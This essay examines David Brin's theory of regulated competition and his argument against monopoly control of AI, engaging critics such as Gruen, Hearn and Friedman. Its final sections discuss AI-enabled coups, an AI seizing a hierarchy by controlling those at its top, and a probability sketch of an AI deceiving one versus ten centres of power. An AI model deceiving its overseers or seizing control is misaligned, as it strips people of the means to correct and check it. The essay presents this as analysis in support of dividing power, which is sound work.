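# David Brin's Enlightenment liberalism and the case against monopoly control of AI

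## Brin's liberalism: competition under fair rules

David Brin is an American physicist, science fiction author and essayist. He argues that modern societies owe their wealth and freedom to competition under fair rules, which lets rival powers expose each other's faults. He uses the term "Enlightenment Experiment" for the roughly 250-year attempt to replace rule by small elites with such competition. More recently he has applied the same reasoning to artificial intelligence (AI), and concludes that neither a few companies nor a government should control the most advanced systems.

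Brin studied astrophysics at Caltech and earned a doctorate in physics at the University of California at San Diego, where he worked on a model of comets, according to the biography on his page for *AiLIEN MINDS*. His novels have won Hugo and Nebula awards, the best-known prizes in science fiction. His nonfiction includes *The Transparent Society* (1998), a book on privacy and openness, and he has kept a blog since 2004.

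Brin set out much of his political theory in a 2000 law-journal article, *Disputation Arenas*, well before the books in which most readers will meet it. *Polemical Judo*, a paperback from late 2019, is a partisan handbook on US politics that he wrote to help opponents of Donald Trump win arguments. In its second chapter, *Underlying beliefs that most of us share*, which he posted on his blog in August 2020, he summarizes his view of competition but does not mention AI. He applies that view to AI mostly in essays and in *Ailien Minds*, a book he announced in March 2026 in *Want perspective & maybe wisdom re: AI?*. He bypassed his regular publishers, who would have needed six months to a year, so that he could revise the text as the field changed. In a January 2026 statement, he said that lawyers, businesses, philosophers and scientists hold each other accountable by competing, and that AI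 systems might do the same.

### Positive-sum games and cheating

Brin borrows a central term, "positive-sum," from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice. A footnote to *Disputation Arenas* defines a positive-sum game as one with strategies under which both sides can win. In a zero-sum game, one player gains exactly what another loses. Suppose two farmers each own goods worth 10. If one takes 3 from the other, they end with 13 and 7, and the total is still 20. If the raid also burns part of the harvest, they may end with 12 and 5, which makes the game negative-sum. If they instead trade wool for grain, and each values what he receives more than what he gives up, both may gain, ending with 13 and 12 for a total of 25.

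Competition fits the definition less neatly than trade does, because contests have losers. A new bakery might cost the old one 4 in profit, earn 3 for itself and save its customers 6 on bread. The town gains 5 overall, even though the old baker is worse off. So when Brin calls regulated competition positive-sum, he must mean that society as a whole gains over many rounds. The old baker buys cheaper shoes because shoemakers compete too, and next year he may come back with better bread. Brin says roughly this in *People Who Don't "Get" Transparency or Positive Sum Games* (2011), writing that even those who never come first see their lives improve year after year. The argument depends on those second chances, so it is much weaker for someone who loses in every contest at once.

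Chapter 2 of *Polemical Judo* lists beliefs that Brin expects most Americans to share if they are worded well, such as support for the rule of law and the scientist's habit of admitting to possible error. One is that people are naturally competitive and that competition makes them creative, but that it is "nearly always wrecked by cheating" unless people cooperate to make rules and appoint referees. By "cheating" he means any use of power, secrecy or rule-breaking to escape a fair contest. A merchant with false weights cheats, and so does a nobleman who keeps commoners out of a trade. Brin (2015) considers the repression that protects inherited privilege the biggest kind of cheating in history.

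Cheating wins so regularly because the winner of one round has the means to rig the next. A company that has beaten its rivals can buy the newcomers, and a party in office can redraw the voting districts. Brin (2016) concludes that competitive institutions do not maintain themselves, and that over six thousand years they have always slid into feudalism, his word for any order in which a small, unaccountable caste holds power. This is a strong claim, and the essay does not support it with a survey of cases.

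Patents show how a rule can change competitors' incentives. Craftsmen who found a better method used to keep it secret to protect their advantage over rivals, and many inventions were lost when their owners died. A patent gives the inventor a temporary privilege in return for publishing the method, which others can then build on. Brin treats this as a practical bargain and firmly rejects the claim that anyone owns an idea by natural right. He concedes that the bargain can break down when competitors steal designs and no court stops them. A firm then does better to return to secrecy, even though everyone ends up poorer.

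### The five arenas

Brin calls the institutions that tame competition "arenas". His 2000 article names science, democracy, the courts and markets. Participants in all of them pursue selfish goals, and Brin expects that to continue, but over the generations people have adjusted the rules to make cheating harder.

In science, researchers compete for discoveries and reputation. They must publish their methods and evidence, and rivals review the work, repeat the experiments and look for mistakes. In a democracy, parties compete for votes under election laws and constitutional limits. Opponents and reporters publicise failures, and voters can dismiss a government whose policies have not worked. Litigants in court compete for a verdict under rules of evidence and procedure. Each side's lawyers cross-examine the other's witnesses, and appeal judges can correct the trial judge. Firms in a market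 compete for customers under laws on contract, fraud and monopoly, and they learn that a product is bad when buyers go elsewhere.

Brin added sport to the list later. It appears in his 2016 essay, and a Potomac Institute summary of one of his talks also names it as the fifth arena. Athletes compete under a rulebook, and referees, drug testers and spectators catch those who break it. Sport is an odd member of the group because it produces no theory, law or product that outlasts the game. Brin uses it as an illustration, since hardly anyone believes that football would be freer or more competitive without a referee.

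In 2000 Brin had a different candidate for the fifth arena, the internet, but he thought it was not ready. He argues in *Disputation Arenas* that each of the older arenas has two phases. Rivals first prepare in safety: scientists in laboratories, politicians in their parties, entrepreneurs in their companies, and litigants in confidential talks with their lawyers. They then meet in a test they cannot easily avoid, such as an election, a trial, a scientific conference or competition on shop shelves. Brin compares this to evolution, in which populations diverge while they are apart and natural selection sorts them when they meet. The internet of 2000 was very good at the first phase but had almost nothing for the second. Groups gathered behind passwords and grew used to caricatures of their opponents, and thoroughly refuted claims reappeared the next day.

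He therefore designed an online debate that would last for weeks or months. Each side posts a position paper, and critics spend a month or more breaking it into separate statements that evidence could prove false. Each side must then paraphrase the other's position, and a jury disqualifies a team that cannot do so accurately. The open argument begins only after this, with a panel of stubborn questioners and wagers on predictions that later events will settle. The opponents need not agree, because Brin means the process mainly for the onlookers, who can take good ideas from both sides. He could point to one early project that was similar, an online forum on sustainability that Caltech and the Rand Corporation ran in 1996, but the full design had not been tried.

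### Reciprocal accountability

In a working arena, powerful parties watch, criticise and check one another, with no single overseer above them all. Brin calls this reciprocal accountability. The idea rests on a psychological claim he makes in *Libertarians and Conservatives must choose* (2011), that people are "supreme rationalizers and self-deceivers". He argues that they are so good at excusing their own errors that they cannot see most of them, while their rivals can see those errors and have every reason to point them out. On this view, a society corrects its delusions by maintaining a supply of motivated critics, who need not be especially wise or kind.

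A ruler's good intentions do not reassure Brin, because he thinks even a small group that sincerely tries to allocate resources for everyone's benefit will do it badly, acting on biased perceptions and too little knowledge. Reciprocal accountability also lets the public notice a good idea when the person who had it is poor and unknown.

In the 2000 article, Brin likens critics to T-cells, immune cells that patrol the body, each alert to a different threat, so that one may catch what another has missed. The comparison implies that critics must know what the powerful are doing, be safe when they say it, and differ enough from their targets not to share their blind spots. Brin emphasizes knowledge most, and holds that the more participants know about what is going on, the healthier the arenas are.

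Brin's evidence that criticism works is mostly impressionistic. He writes that for every crisis that surprises society, a thousand others were avoided because someone gave warning in time. Nobody can count the disasters that did not happen, so the figure is rhetorical. To his credit, Brin also cites two writers who think the constant criticism and alarm do harm. The linguist Deborah Tannen, in *The Argument Culture*, describes much public fighting as a reflex that serves no purpose, and Barry Glassner, in *The Culture of Fear*, argues that exaggerated warnings give Americans a false picture of the dangers they face. Brin partly agrees with both but replies that the noisy system still finds more errors than any other. The strength of this reply depends on how well the second phase of each arena separates true alarms from false ones.

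### Blind markets and central planning

Brin praises competition but rejects laissez-faire, the doctrine that the state should leave markets alone. He rejects central planning on much the same grounds.

Brin opposes central planning with an argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek, that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among too many people for any office to collect. A hundred thousand civil servants, however honest and well trained, cannot match hundreds of millions of buyers and sellers who each know their own circumstances. Brin grants that computers and better models let planners stay competent a little longer, but he expects the complexity of a rich economy to defeat them in the end. He then turns the same argument against admirers of free markets. Some 5,000 executives, he says, sit on each other's boards, vote on each other's pay, trade inside information and conspire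 against competitors. If the state steps back, decisions about allocating resources pass to this group, which is smaller than the civil service and just as prone to shared delusions.

A reader objected under the essay that the top is less closed than this, since 14 of the 30 companies in the Dow Jones share index had joined within the previous 14 years. That is a fair point against a permanent caste, though newcomers can also collude. Brin presents Adam Smith, the eighteenth-century founder of economics, as an ally who thought that great disparities of wealth destroy competition. In *David Brin and Adam Smith*, the economist David Friedman (2011) accused Brin of misusing Smith's authority just as Brin says conservatives do. The dispute affects Brin's claim to be Smith's heir more than his theory, which could be right whatever Smith believed.

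In his 2016 essay, Brin decides how much the state should do by assigning the burden of proof. Measures that widen opportunity, such as schools, sanitation and child nutrition, add capable competitors, so he would let them go ahead unless opponents can show that the problem has a private solution. But supporters of measures that level incomes or wealth must make the case for them, because the arenas need unequal rewards to keep people trying. He thinks they could easily make that case in the America of 2016.

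### Trust, norms and the referee

The Australian economist Nicholas Gruen replied to Brin in 2016, in *Open, decentralised systems of collective intelligence and action*, a post on the blog Club Troppo. Brin had written that reciprocal accountability is another way to say "get everybody competing". Gruen shares his enthusiasm for systems that work without central direction but finds the reduction of accountability to competition "too impatient". Branches of government test each other's limits, but they also have to cooperate to govern. Scientists compete within norms that oblige them to share what they find. Toyota moved decisions from managers down to teams on the factory floor, gave its workers about ten times as much training as their American counterparts received, and relied on their pride in the work. Many programmers write open-source software, whose code anyone may use and alter,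 for its own sake. These examples show that a system can spread decisions among many people without setting them against each other, a distinction Brin does not make.

Gruen developed the point in *Trust and the competition delusion* (2020), an essay in *Griffith Review*. The delusion is to prize competition while neglecting the terms on which people compete. His best example comes from the courts, one of Brin's arenas. In English-speaking countries, each party to a lawsuit picks and pays its own expert witnesses, who tend to favour the side that hired them. In much of continental Europe, the court appoints the experts. Both systems are competitive, but in the first the litigants have taken over part of the court's job, and Gruen thinks that both truth and trust suffer. Auditing has the same flaw, since companies choose the firms that check their accounts. In science, he argues, universities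 and governments began to reward the number and prominence of publications while peer review and replication were underfunded. He cites a finding that other researchers could reproduce only 11 per cent of a set of preclinical cancer studies.

Gruen's criticism of the slogan is right, but it applies less to Brin's fuller theory. Brin writes in chapter 2 that competition and cooperation "are not opposites", and he treats the rules and referees as products of cooperation. He could accept all of Gruen's examples as cases of bad rules and call for better ones.

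That reply does not explain where good referees come from. Everyone gains from an impartial referee, but each contestant would gain more from a friendly one, and the strongest contestants have the most resources to get one. Brin can answer that rivals will watch the referee too, but then somebody has to judge their complaints. The system needs people who care more about the fairness of the contest than about who wins. Gruen makes this point directly, using the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's story of a child who learns chess for candy. She has a reason to cheat while she plays only for the candy, but not once she cares about playing well. Brin's own design implicitly depends on people who care about fairness, though his theory of selfish contestants does not explain how a society produces them. The online debates of *Disputation Arenas* need goodwill in the early trials and moderators with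 a passion for neutral rigour.

Jonathan Hearn, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, gives a scholarly account of much the same institutions in *In Defence of Competition* (2023). He uses the phrase "domestication of competition" for the channelling of conflicts over power, resources and status into rule-governed arenas, where companies, parties and universities compete and open violence stays in check. He describes these arenas as developing alongside one another as religion and aristocratic kinship lost their hold on European societies. His account closely resembles Brin's, and both men see a suspicion of authority in liberal societies.

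Brin values competition because it finds errors, while Hearn is more interested in how it makes people accept unequal power. The winner of an election or a market contest seems entitled to the prize, and *The Domestication of Competition* (2023) compares such contests to religious ritual. A contest can make power acceptable without exposing any error. An orderly, undisputed election may still leave a bad policy in place, so public acceptance of a contest is poor evidence that it corrects mistakes. Hearn also calls competition a sword that "cuts both ways", because it helps to create concentrated power as well as giving people grounds to challenge it.

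He adds a condition that chapter 2 lacks: competition works best inside bounded spheres such as business, democracy and science. Some of its worst distortions come when winners in one sphere use their winnings in another, as when money interferes with politics. A referee within each sphere cannot prevent this, because someone can earn a fortune within the market's rules and then spend it on elections. Brin warned in 2016 that growing disparities of wealth warp both politics and markets. The remedies he discusses there, inheritance tax and progressive income tax, limit how large a fortune can grow but do not restrict what its owner may buy with it.

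## What Brin means by feudalism

Brin expects feudalism to result when the wealthy buy political power generation after generation. The ruling caste may own land, factories or, on paper, nothing. In his 2006 essay *Political Totemism and the Danger of Metaphors*, he puts Soviet party officials in the same class as barons because both decided from above what people should produce and who should get it. He calls this "guided allocation of resources" and thinks it matters little which group does it.

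Historians use the word more narrowly, and some avoid it. In the textbook version, a medieval lord granted a vassal land, called a fief, and the vassal owed him military service in return. The medievalist Elizabeth A. R. Brown argued in *The Tyranny of a Construct* (1974) that even this is too neat, because later writers had forced many different local arrangements into one system. Her criticism does not refute Brin's claim about ruling castes, since he could make it under another name. But the name is misleading in one respect, because many medieval kings had to bargain with dukes, bishops and towns that held powers of their own, and Brin's theory counts divided power as an advantage.

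For Karl Marx, feudalism was a stage of history in which landowners lived off the labour of dependent peasants, and capitalism was the stage that followed. Marx defined classes by their relation to the means of production, such as land and factories. Brin doesn't divide history into such stages. He thinks feudalism can return at any time, under any technology, and that officials who legally own nothing can run it. He also believes that reform within a market economy can prevent it. In "No, you don't get Adam Smith... and other rationalizations", chapter 11 of *Polemical Judo* (2020), he writes that the growth of the American middle class after 1945 refuted Marx's predictions, but that today's oligarchs are making them come true.

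The Greek economist Yanis Varoufakis uses "feudalism" in a more specific sense in his 2023 book *Technofeudalism*. He argues that a new system has already replaced capitalism, in which the owners of digital platforms collect rent from everyone who trades on them. Brin thinks capitalism still exists and is worth saving from a very old threat.

### Pyramid and diamond

Brin pictures the two kinds of society as a pyramid and a diamond. In the pyramid, a few people at the top direct the labour of the masses below. In the diamond, a few people grow rich by selling things that others want, and most of the population lives not far below them in comfort, education and political influence. The diamond narrows at the bottom because few people are poor, and those few have a good chance of rising. Brin admits that the United States has never fully achieved a diamond. He does not think socialism can,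 because in his view flattening a pyramid by force makes everyone poor and puts new bullies in charge.

The picture combines how much people own with how much say they have. In a comment on *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence* (January 2026), one reader objected that East Germany had been a diamond too, with dissidents at the bottom, the party leadership at the top, and a broad middle that had food, housing, work and child care. Brin can answer that his definition requires the middle to have political influence, and East Germany's had none. Income figures alone are therefore not enough to tell a diamond from a pyramid. Another reader, John Viril, pointed out that diamond-shaped societies consist largely of pyramids, since nearly every company has a boss at the top. This is consistent with Brin's theory as long as the companies have real rivals.

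### Suspicion of authority

Brin thinks Americans of all parties share a reflex he calls suspicion of authority. In *Our Favorite Cliché*, he traces it to films, comics and novels. One director casts oligarchs as the villains and another casts government plotters, and neither director notices the common theme.

In chapter 2 of *Polemical Judo*, Brin writes that conservatives expect tyranny from academics, communists and bureaucrats, while liberals expect it from billionaires, racists and corporations. He argues that "All power centers are inherently dangerous!", including university departments. He would like each side to listen to the other's warnings, because each tends to watch for danger from only one direction.

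Brin himself fears aristocrats more than popular uprisings. In the 2006 essay, he argues that aristocrats have ruined many market societies, including Heian Japan and the early caliphate of Baghdad, and that popular uprisings have permanently ruined few. But he does not regard the state as a safe counterweight. He writes that regulations get worse with age, as the industries they govern learn to profit from them. He praises the Carter and Clinton administrations for removing rules on airlines, trucking, banking and telecommunications that, he says, had begun as checks on the powerful and ended up protecting monopolists.

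### How wealth becomes power

Chapter 11 describes a cycle in which rich people use their money to influence lawmakers, the lawmakers change the rules in rich people's favour, and the extra income pays for more influence. One of Brin's main examples is the stock buyback, in which a company buys its own shares. This tends to raise the share price and the bonuses of executives whose pay depends on it, and it leaves less money for research and new factories. Before a 1982 rule gave companies some legal protection, large buybacks exposed them to charges of manipulating the market, but no general ban existed, so Brin overstates the case when he writes that an earlier generation banned buybacks.

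Economists use "rent" to mean income from owning something scarce or protected rather than from producing something. Brin claims that most rich people put windfalls, such as tax cuts, into assets with a safe return. This raises the prices of existing houses, shares and paintings, and investors outbid young families for first homes. He exempts many technology founders, who put their money back into research and new ventures.

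Brin's favourite evidence is the velocity of money, the number of times a year that the average dollar pays for new goods and services. Bridge workers soon spend their wages at the grocer's, and the grocer's staff spend the money again, while a billionaire's extra dollar goes into an asset. In *the velocity of money and revolution* (2018), Brin blames the fall in velocity on disparities of wealth and assigns almost no role to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The statistic is too weak to support that conclusion, because velocity is a year's spending divided by the stock of money. If a country spends 20 trillion dollars a year and has a money stock of 10 trillion, velocity is 2. If the stock grows to 16 trillion while spending stays the same, velocity falls to 1.25, even if the distribution of wealth has not changed.

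His argument about executive pay is better. In a competitive market, very high pay should attract more candidates until pay falls. American executives' pay has kept climbing, so perhaps something is keeping rivals out. Defenders reply that executive talent is as rare as a basketball star's. Brin answers that basketball teams measure everything their players do, and that many executives avoid any comparable test.

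### Remedies and precedents

Brin wants to interrupt this cycle and still let people get rich. In another 2018 post, he calls the anti-monopoly laws of earlier generations "pro-enterprise". He suggests taxing monopoly and passive rents much as governments tax tobacco, because he thinks they harm everyone else. In *More on why OUTCOMES show Republican "economics" betrays markets, fiscal sense* (2020), the second half of chapter 11, he backs a petition by retired officers and officials against anonymous shell companies, which hide their owners from the public and the law.

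He also defends "moderate resets", occasional redistributions that keep the market in place. His precedents include the break-up of great estates after the American Revolution, the emancipation of the slaves, the antitrust laws of the 1890s and Franklin Roosevelt's reforms. He adds the GI Bill, which opened universities to a million veterans of the Second World War. He says that markets survived each of these resets and then thrived.

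Some of these precedents are better than others. Brin wrote in the 2018 essay that the Founders redistributed a quarter of the wealth and land, and in chapter 11 that they redistributed up to a third of the land. In 2006 he gave most of the credit to laws against primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits the land, and wrote that these laws forced owners to divide their estates equally. In fact, they mainly covered people who died without a will, and others could still leave their land as they wished. Emancipation was not a moderate reform, since it came through a war that killed more than 600,000 people. The GI Bill is a much better example because it added competitors without seizing anyone's property, though Brin notes that its benefits went mainly to white people. It is harder to show that redistribution caused the prosperity that followed. After 1945, for example, American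 factories also had few undamaged rivals abroad.

### The dispute over Adam Smith

Brin presents this programme as a return to Adam Smith. In their 2011 dispute, Friedman asked him for a passage where Smith says that disparities in wealth destroy competition. Brin instead quoted *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, where Smith says that people's readiness to admire the rich and despise the poor corrupts their moral sentiments. Friedman replied that this has nothing to do with competition. He added that Smith mostly attacked merchants and manufacturers, and tried to persuade landowners that good policy was in their interest too.

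Brin called the request nit-picking and said he did not have the hour he would need to find the passage. He argued that Smith had to be careful because lords could have him arrested. He also argued that Friedman had conceded the main point, that people with money bend government to their own benefit.

Smith's text favours Friedman on the narrow question. In *The Wealth of Nations*, Smith writes that dealers always have an interest in narrowing the competition, and he criticises guilds, monopolies and trade barriers. He also says that the landlords' interest is inseparable from society's. Brin heads a section of chapter 11 with Smith's line about the "vile maxim of the masters of mankind", all for themselves and nothing for others. The line comes from Smith's account of how the great lords lost their power. Once they could spend their rents on luxuries such as diamond buckles, they stopped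 feeding the armed followers who had made them dangerous.

But Smith was critical of great estates. He attacked primogeniture, complained that landlords "love to reap where they never sowed", and thought it reasonable for the rich to pay somewhat more than their proportional share of tax. The last point counts against Friedman, who had cited only Smith's general maxim that people should pay in proportion to their income. On a Chicago Booth podcast, the Georgetown scholar Glory Liu says Smith saw economic life as a series of contests over power, in which institutions determine who gets what. So Smith supports Brin's claim that powerful people bend the rules to escape competition, but the further claim that inequality itself destroys competition is mostly Brin's own.

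Brin has continued to cite Smith. In an exchange with the investor John Mauldin that FXStreet (2014) published, he wrote that Smith "warned us incessantly" about collusive oligarchs. A footnote to chapter 11 contains a better defence, though it comes from the writer David Korten. Korten argues that Smith's ideal market works only if no buyer or seller is large enough to move the price, and that this assumes a fair degree of economic equality. That is a reasonable inference from Smith, and it would have supported Brin's argument in 2011 better than the passage he chose.

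### The 6,000-year claim

Brin's largest historical claim is that 99 per cent of societies over the past 6,000 years have been pyramid-shaped. He cites no count, and in 2006 and 2011 he gave the period as 4,000 years. When challenged, he limits the claim to societies with metal and farming.

The best scholarly support for Brin's view comes from Douglass North, John Joseph Wallis and Barry Weingast in *Violence and Social Orders* (2009). In what they call a limited-access order, a ruling coalition reserves valuable trades, land and the right to form organisations for its own members. In an open-access order, any citizen may start a company or a party. They find that limited access was the rule until the nineteenth century, and estimate that only about 15 per cent of people now live under open access. Their explanation fits Brin's view less well, because they argue that these privileges, some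 of which he calls cheating, help to keep the peace. Armed men who live off a monopoly have something to lose from a war, so a reformer who takes away their privileges may start a civil war.

The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow dispute the familiar story of how inequality arose. In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), they describe the world before farming as one of "bold social experiments". Bruce Bower, in *‘The Dawn of Everything’ rewrites 40,000 years of human history*, writes that, in their view, social systems were flexible and did not inevitably produce great inequality. Much of their evidence is too early to affect Brin's percentage. It counts more against his belief that feudalism comes directly from human nature, since people with the same nature lived in many other ways. They also think that around AD 300 the people of Teotihuacan, in Mexico, stopped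 building great pyramids and instead built good housing for most of the city's inhabitants. Brin could exclude this later case because the city lacked metal tools.

The science fiction writer Michael Flynn attacked the claim in *Henchmen and Oligarchs* (2020). He argued that if nearly all societies were oligarchies, then most periods of stagnation happened under them, but so did most periods of progress. His examples were technology in feudal Europe and art under the tyrants of Renaissance Italy. In a reply, a commenter who appears to be Brin proposes comparing progress per person per year, and names Athens, Florence, Venice and the Netherlands as winners. The logic is sound. Suppose that 99 pyramid-shaped societies of equal size produce one invention each in a century, and one diamond-shaped society of that size produces 20. The pyramids account for 99 of the 119 inventions, but the diamond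 is 20 times as inventive as each pyramid. However, the reply includes no real figures, and another commenter pointed out that Venice was the classic Italian oligarchy.

In the argument with Friedman, Brin suggested rolling dice to pick decades and places at random, and asking each time who the enemies of freedom were. It is a good idea, but neither man carried it out. The result would depend heavily on how feudalism is defined. Imperial China, for example, chose many of its officials, the mandarins, by examination. If they count as feudal because they formed a small, unaccountable caste, the word covers almost any ruling group, and the 99 per cent claim is nearly true by definition.

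### The instability concession

In January 2026, Brin conceded that the diamond "may be less stable than pyramids of power". He called pyramids "attractor states", meaning conditions towards which a system drifts from many starting points. A diamond, by contrast, needs continual correction to last. Brin still holds that the diamond is far more creative than all other systems combined, but he allowed that it is too early to judge China, where a narrow party elite oversees more competitive systems below it. He had similar doubts in 2006, when he wondered whether the last two centuries were "just a fluke".

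Given this concession, Brin cannot defend the diamond by saying that it lasts longer. A defender of pyramids can reply that a less creative system may achieve more in total if it lasts long enough. For example, ten units of progress a year for 250 years come to 2,500, while one unit a year for 3,000 years comes to 3,000. Brin needs either a much larger gap in creativity, which he believes exists, or a way to make the diamond last.

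Individual pyramids also fall. In his history of collapse, Luke Kemp puts the average life of the states he studied at 326 years, so the American republic, at 250, is not unusually short-lived. But when a pyramid falls, another usually replaces it, while diamonds don't tend to return. North, Wallis and Weingast are more hopeful, because they think open politics and open markets protect each other once both exist.

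The concession weakens Brin's remedies most. If every generation must rebalance the diamond, the people best placed to do it will often be those who gain from leaving it unbalanced. Several of his precedents followed a revolution, a civil war, a depression or a world war, when the usual winners were weak or frightened. Brin does not explain how to get the same result without such a crisis, though in 2006 he thought Americans would probably "come up with something".

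## Why Brin opposes company and government monopolies over AI

Brin fears that AI would give a small ruling caste powers that no earlier one had. In *Central Control over AI... and everything else* (Brin, 2018), he warns that nobody could question an elite that commanded such systems. He argues that people with unaccountable power abuse it, whatever their ideology, and that rulers who silence critics cannot correct their own mistakes. He also argues that control of advanced AI would concentrate power further, and that an AI could take over a ready-made hierarchy from the people who run it.

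OpenAI and Anthropic show how companies can keep power after the promises that came with it lapse. Schneier and Sanders (2026) recall in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the founders of both feared what companies such as Google and Meta would do with AI, and said their own labs could be trusted to develop it for humanity. They argue that market incentives then turned both labs into corporate giants that protect investors' value. This is evidence that the founders were under pressure, but not that they abused their power. The premise also applies only to unaccountable power. An elected government answers to voters and courts, so Brin needs a further argument to rule out every kind of public control.

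### The reply to Feng Xiang

Brin wrote the 2018 essay in answer to Feng Xiang, a law professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In *AI Will Spell The End Of Capitalism*, Feng predicted that if markets control AI, a few data billionaires will collect the wealth that robots create while masses of workers lose their jobs. He argued that Western law protects private property above all else, so companies can move profits offshore and disclaim any duty to provide work, whereas the Chinese state at least monitors Alibaba and Tencent. He also thought AI might fix an old weakness of planned economies, which is that planners lack a good substitute for the market prices from which producers learn what people want. A system that processes huge amounts of data and adjusts to the results might supply one. Feng compared AI to nuclear and biochemical weapons, which he thought only a strong and stable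 state could keep safe, and he wanted to bar private owners from exclusive control of the core platforms.

Brin accepts much of Feng's diagnosis. He agrees that wealth is concentrating and that job losses will require a new social contract, though he would rather give every citizen a share in the means of production than pay a universal income. He also attributes to Feng a warning that unsupervised AI might threaten humanity's existence, but that warning is not in Feng's essay.

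Brin's main reply is that central planning always reaches a limit. Soviet planners built up steel, dams and railways in the 1930s, but by the 1950s they could not produce a refrigerator that people wanted. Japan's trade ministry and industrial groups did much better with consumer goods in the 1980s, but then failed to develop the service economy. China's planners have relied on computer models and hope that AI will help them succeed where Japan failed. Brin expects them to fail too, because small ruling castes "always, always crush criticism" and so feed their delusions into the AI.

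The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey gives the pattern better support in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025). He reports that Japanese car workers were 17 per cent more productive than Americans by 1980, and that about two-thirds of Japanese research and development aimed at improving processes. This focus served Japan well until innovation moved to software. American antitrust policy pushed IBM to sell its software separately from its computers and broke up the telephone monopoly AT&T, which left room for start-ups. Frey draws on Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge, and adds that lacking this knowledge hurts planners most when nobody yet knows which technology will work.

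That supports Brin's claim that there is a wall, but not his explanation for it. Neither Japan nor postwar France, another of Frey's examples, crushed its critics, and both still struggled. One of Frey's points about AI is also out of date. He argued that scale alone would not bring breakthroughs, since language models had grown 10,000-fold between 2019 and 2024 and still scored about 5 per cent on ARC, a test of abstract reasoning. OpenAI's reasoning models, beginning with o3, scored far above that on the original version of the test. New methods probably explain part of the improvement, but one of the big AI companies achieved it.

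China is harder to judge. Frey says that the Chinese government steers licences, credit and contracts to politically reliable conglomerates, while the most innovative firms, such as DeepSeek, tend to lack strong political connections. If so, China's success in AI owes a good deal to competition inside China and is weak evidence of what planners could do with the technology.

AI might also let a dictator censor complaints and still learn what people want, by tracking what they buy and search for. But he would find it much harder to learn that his own policy was mistaken if his officials were afraid to say so and his engineers had trained the system on approved opinions. Alfred Differ, a reader of Brin's essay, suggested that an AI could make planning work only by changing people until they were simple enough to plan for.

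### A hierarchy that an AI could inherit

Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police and clerks, who can refuse orders. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report from the research group Forethought, warns that a small group could seize power by using AI systems to do this work instead. A leader whose AI obeys him alone no longer needs the consent of many people. The danger is the same with a president or a chief executive, so the report supports Brin's premise that control of AI would concentrate power, and his refusal to trust either governments or companies with that control.

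Brin adds that the new ruler might not stay in charge. In a strict hierarchy, everyone obeys those at the top without question, so an AI much smarter than its masters would only have to control those at the top. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* similarly argues that anyone who attempts such a coup has to trust the AI to carry it out and cannot easily use other people to keep it in check.

Dividing power would make it harder for an AI to take control by deception. Suppose an AI has an even chance of deceiving any one centre of power. If there is only one centre, the AI has a one in two chance of taking control. If it has to deceive ten centres that judge independently, its chance falls to about one in a thousand. But if all ten take advice from copies of the same model, they may fail together, and the chance rises back towards one half.

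A monopoly's AI might go on obeying, though Brin asks whether any outcome except takeover is "even remotely possible". If it did obey, a human tyranny would have an unusually capable servant, so his objection to the monopoly would hold even if his prediction is wrong.

### The reply to Eric Schmidt

Brin is just as critical of the companies. In *Contemplating life*, Brin (2024) responds to *Mapping AI’s Rapid Advance*, an interview with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, by Nathan Gardels of the magazine Noema. Schmidt expects millions of AI agents, programs that can learn and act for their users, to start working together. He trusts well-run Western companies to behave because they have shareholders and can be sued, thinks governments have mostly done the right thing, and wants limits on the spread of the most powerful systems.

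Brin sees three visions of AI's future as clichés. In the first, companies are feudal lords in their castles who promise to restrain their own warriors. In the second, the government is a king whose regulations cannot keep up with systems that may rewrite themselves in seconds. In the third, AIs copy themselves through every barrier until they either choke the internet or merge into Skynet, the machine that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

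Brin had drawn up the list differently a year earlier. *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (Brin 2023) gives the standard "formats" for AI as the corporate slave, the ever-expanding blob and Skynet. A post from May 2023 groups government and corporate control together. The 2024 version separates them into king and lords, and makes Skynet one possible result of uncontrolled spread. The May 2023 grouping suits his theory better because it treats company and state ownership as the same mistake. The image of the king blurs the difference between a government that owns AI and one that regulates it, and Brin's own arenas need regulation.

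Brin is also unfair to Schmidt. He finds a contradiction between millions of agents and limits on proliferation, but Schmidt separates the two, imagining a few extremely powerful computers on guarded army bases and many weaker systems in general use. Schmidt also tells Gardels that private companies should verify what the labs do, and that the job will come down to "AI checking AI" because human monitors cannot manage it alone. This is close to what Brin wants, yet he complains that nobody in the field, including Schmidt, shows any interest in such methods.

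### A moratorium or a treaty

If neither companies nor governments are fit to control AI, one response is to pause its development. Brin considers this in *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*, an excerpt from *Ailien Minds* published in Metro Silicon Valley. He admits that a scientific moratorium worked once, in the mid-1970s, when biologists suspended some recombinant DNA experiments, met at Asilomar in California, and agreed on safety procedures that served for almost half a century. He says it worked because the laboratories were few, known to one another, open and mature, and because their governments agreed.

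Brin sees none of those conditions in AI. Some developers expect trillions in profit, others work in secret, and a ban that people resented would drive talent to the secret laboratories. He cites Qian Xuesen, the rocket scientist whom American anti-communists drove out in the 1950s and who then built up China's missile programme. Brin thinks the most dangerous secret research goes on at about a dozen Wall Street trading houses, though he gives no evidence of what they have built.

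The leading developers are easier to find than this suggests. They need many specialized chips, and Frey put Nvidia's share of that market at about 92 per cent in 2025, so a government could learn a lot by watching one supplier. But Schneier and Sanders place open-source and Chinese models only a few months behind the best. If a pause bound only the leading American developers, others would soon overtake them.

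Brin's own remedy, from the 2018 essay, is a two-sentence international treaty. It would require anyone who claims to own something, whether a house, a company or an algorithm, to say so openly. The owners must be living people or fully transparent foundations, and no more than two layers of shell companies may hide them. Brin was thinking partly of work by the law professors Shawn Bayern and Lynn LoPucki. Bayern had shown in 2014 that a person can give an algorithm a kind of legal personhood by putting it in charge of a limited liability company, and LoPucki expected such companies to prosper first in crime.

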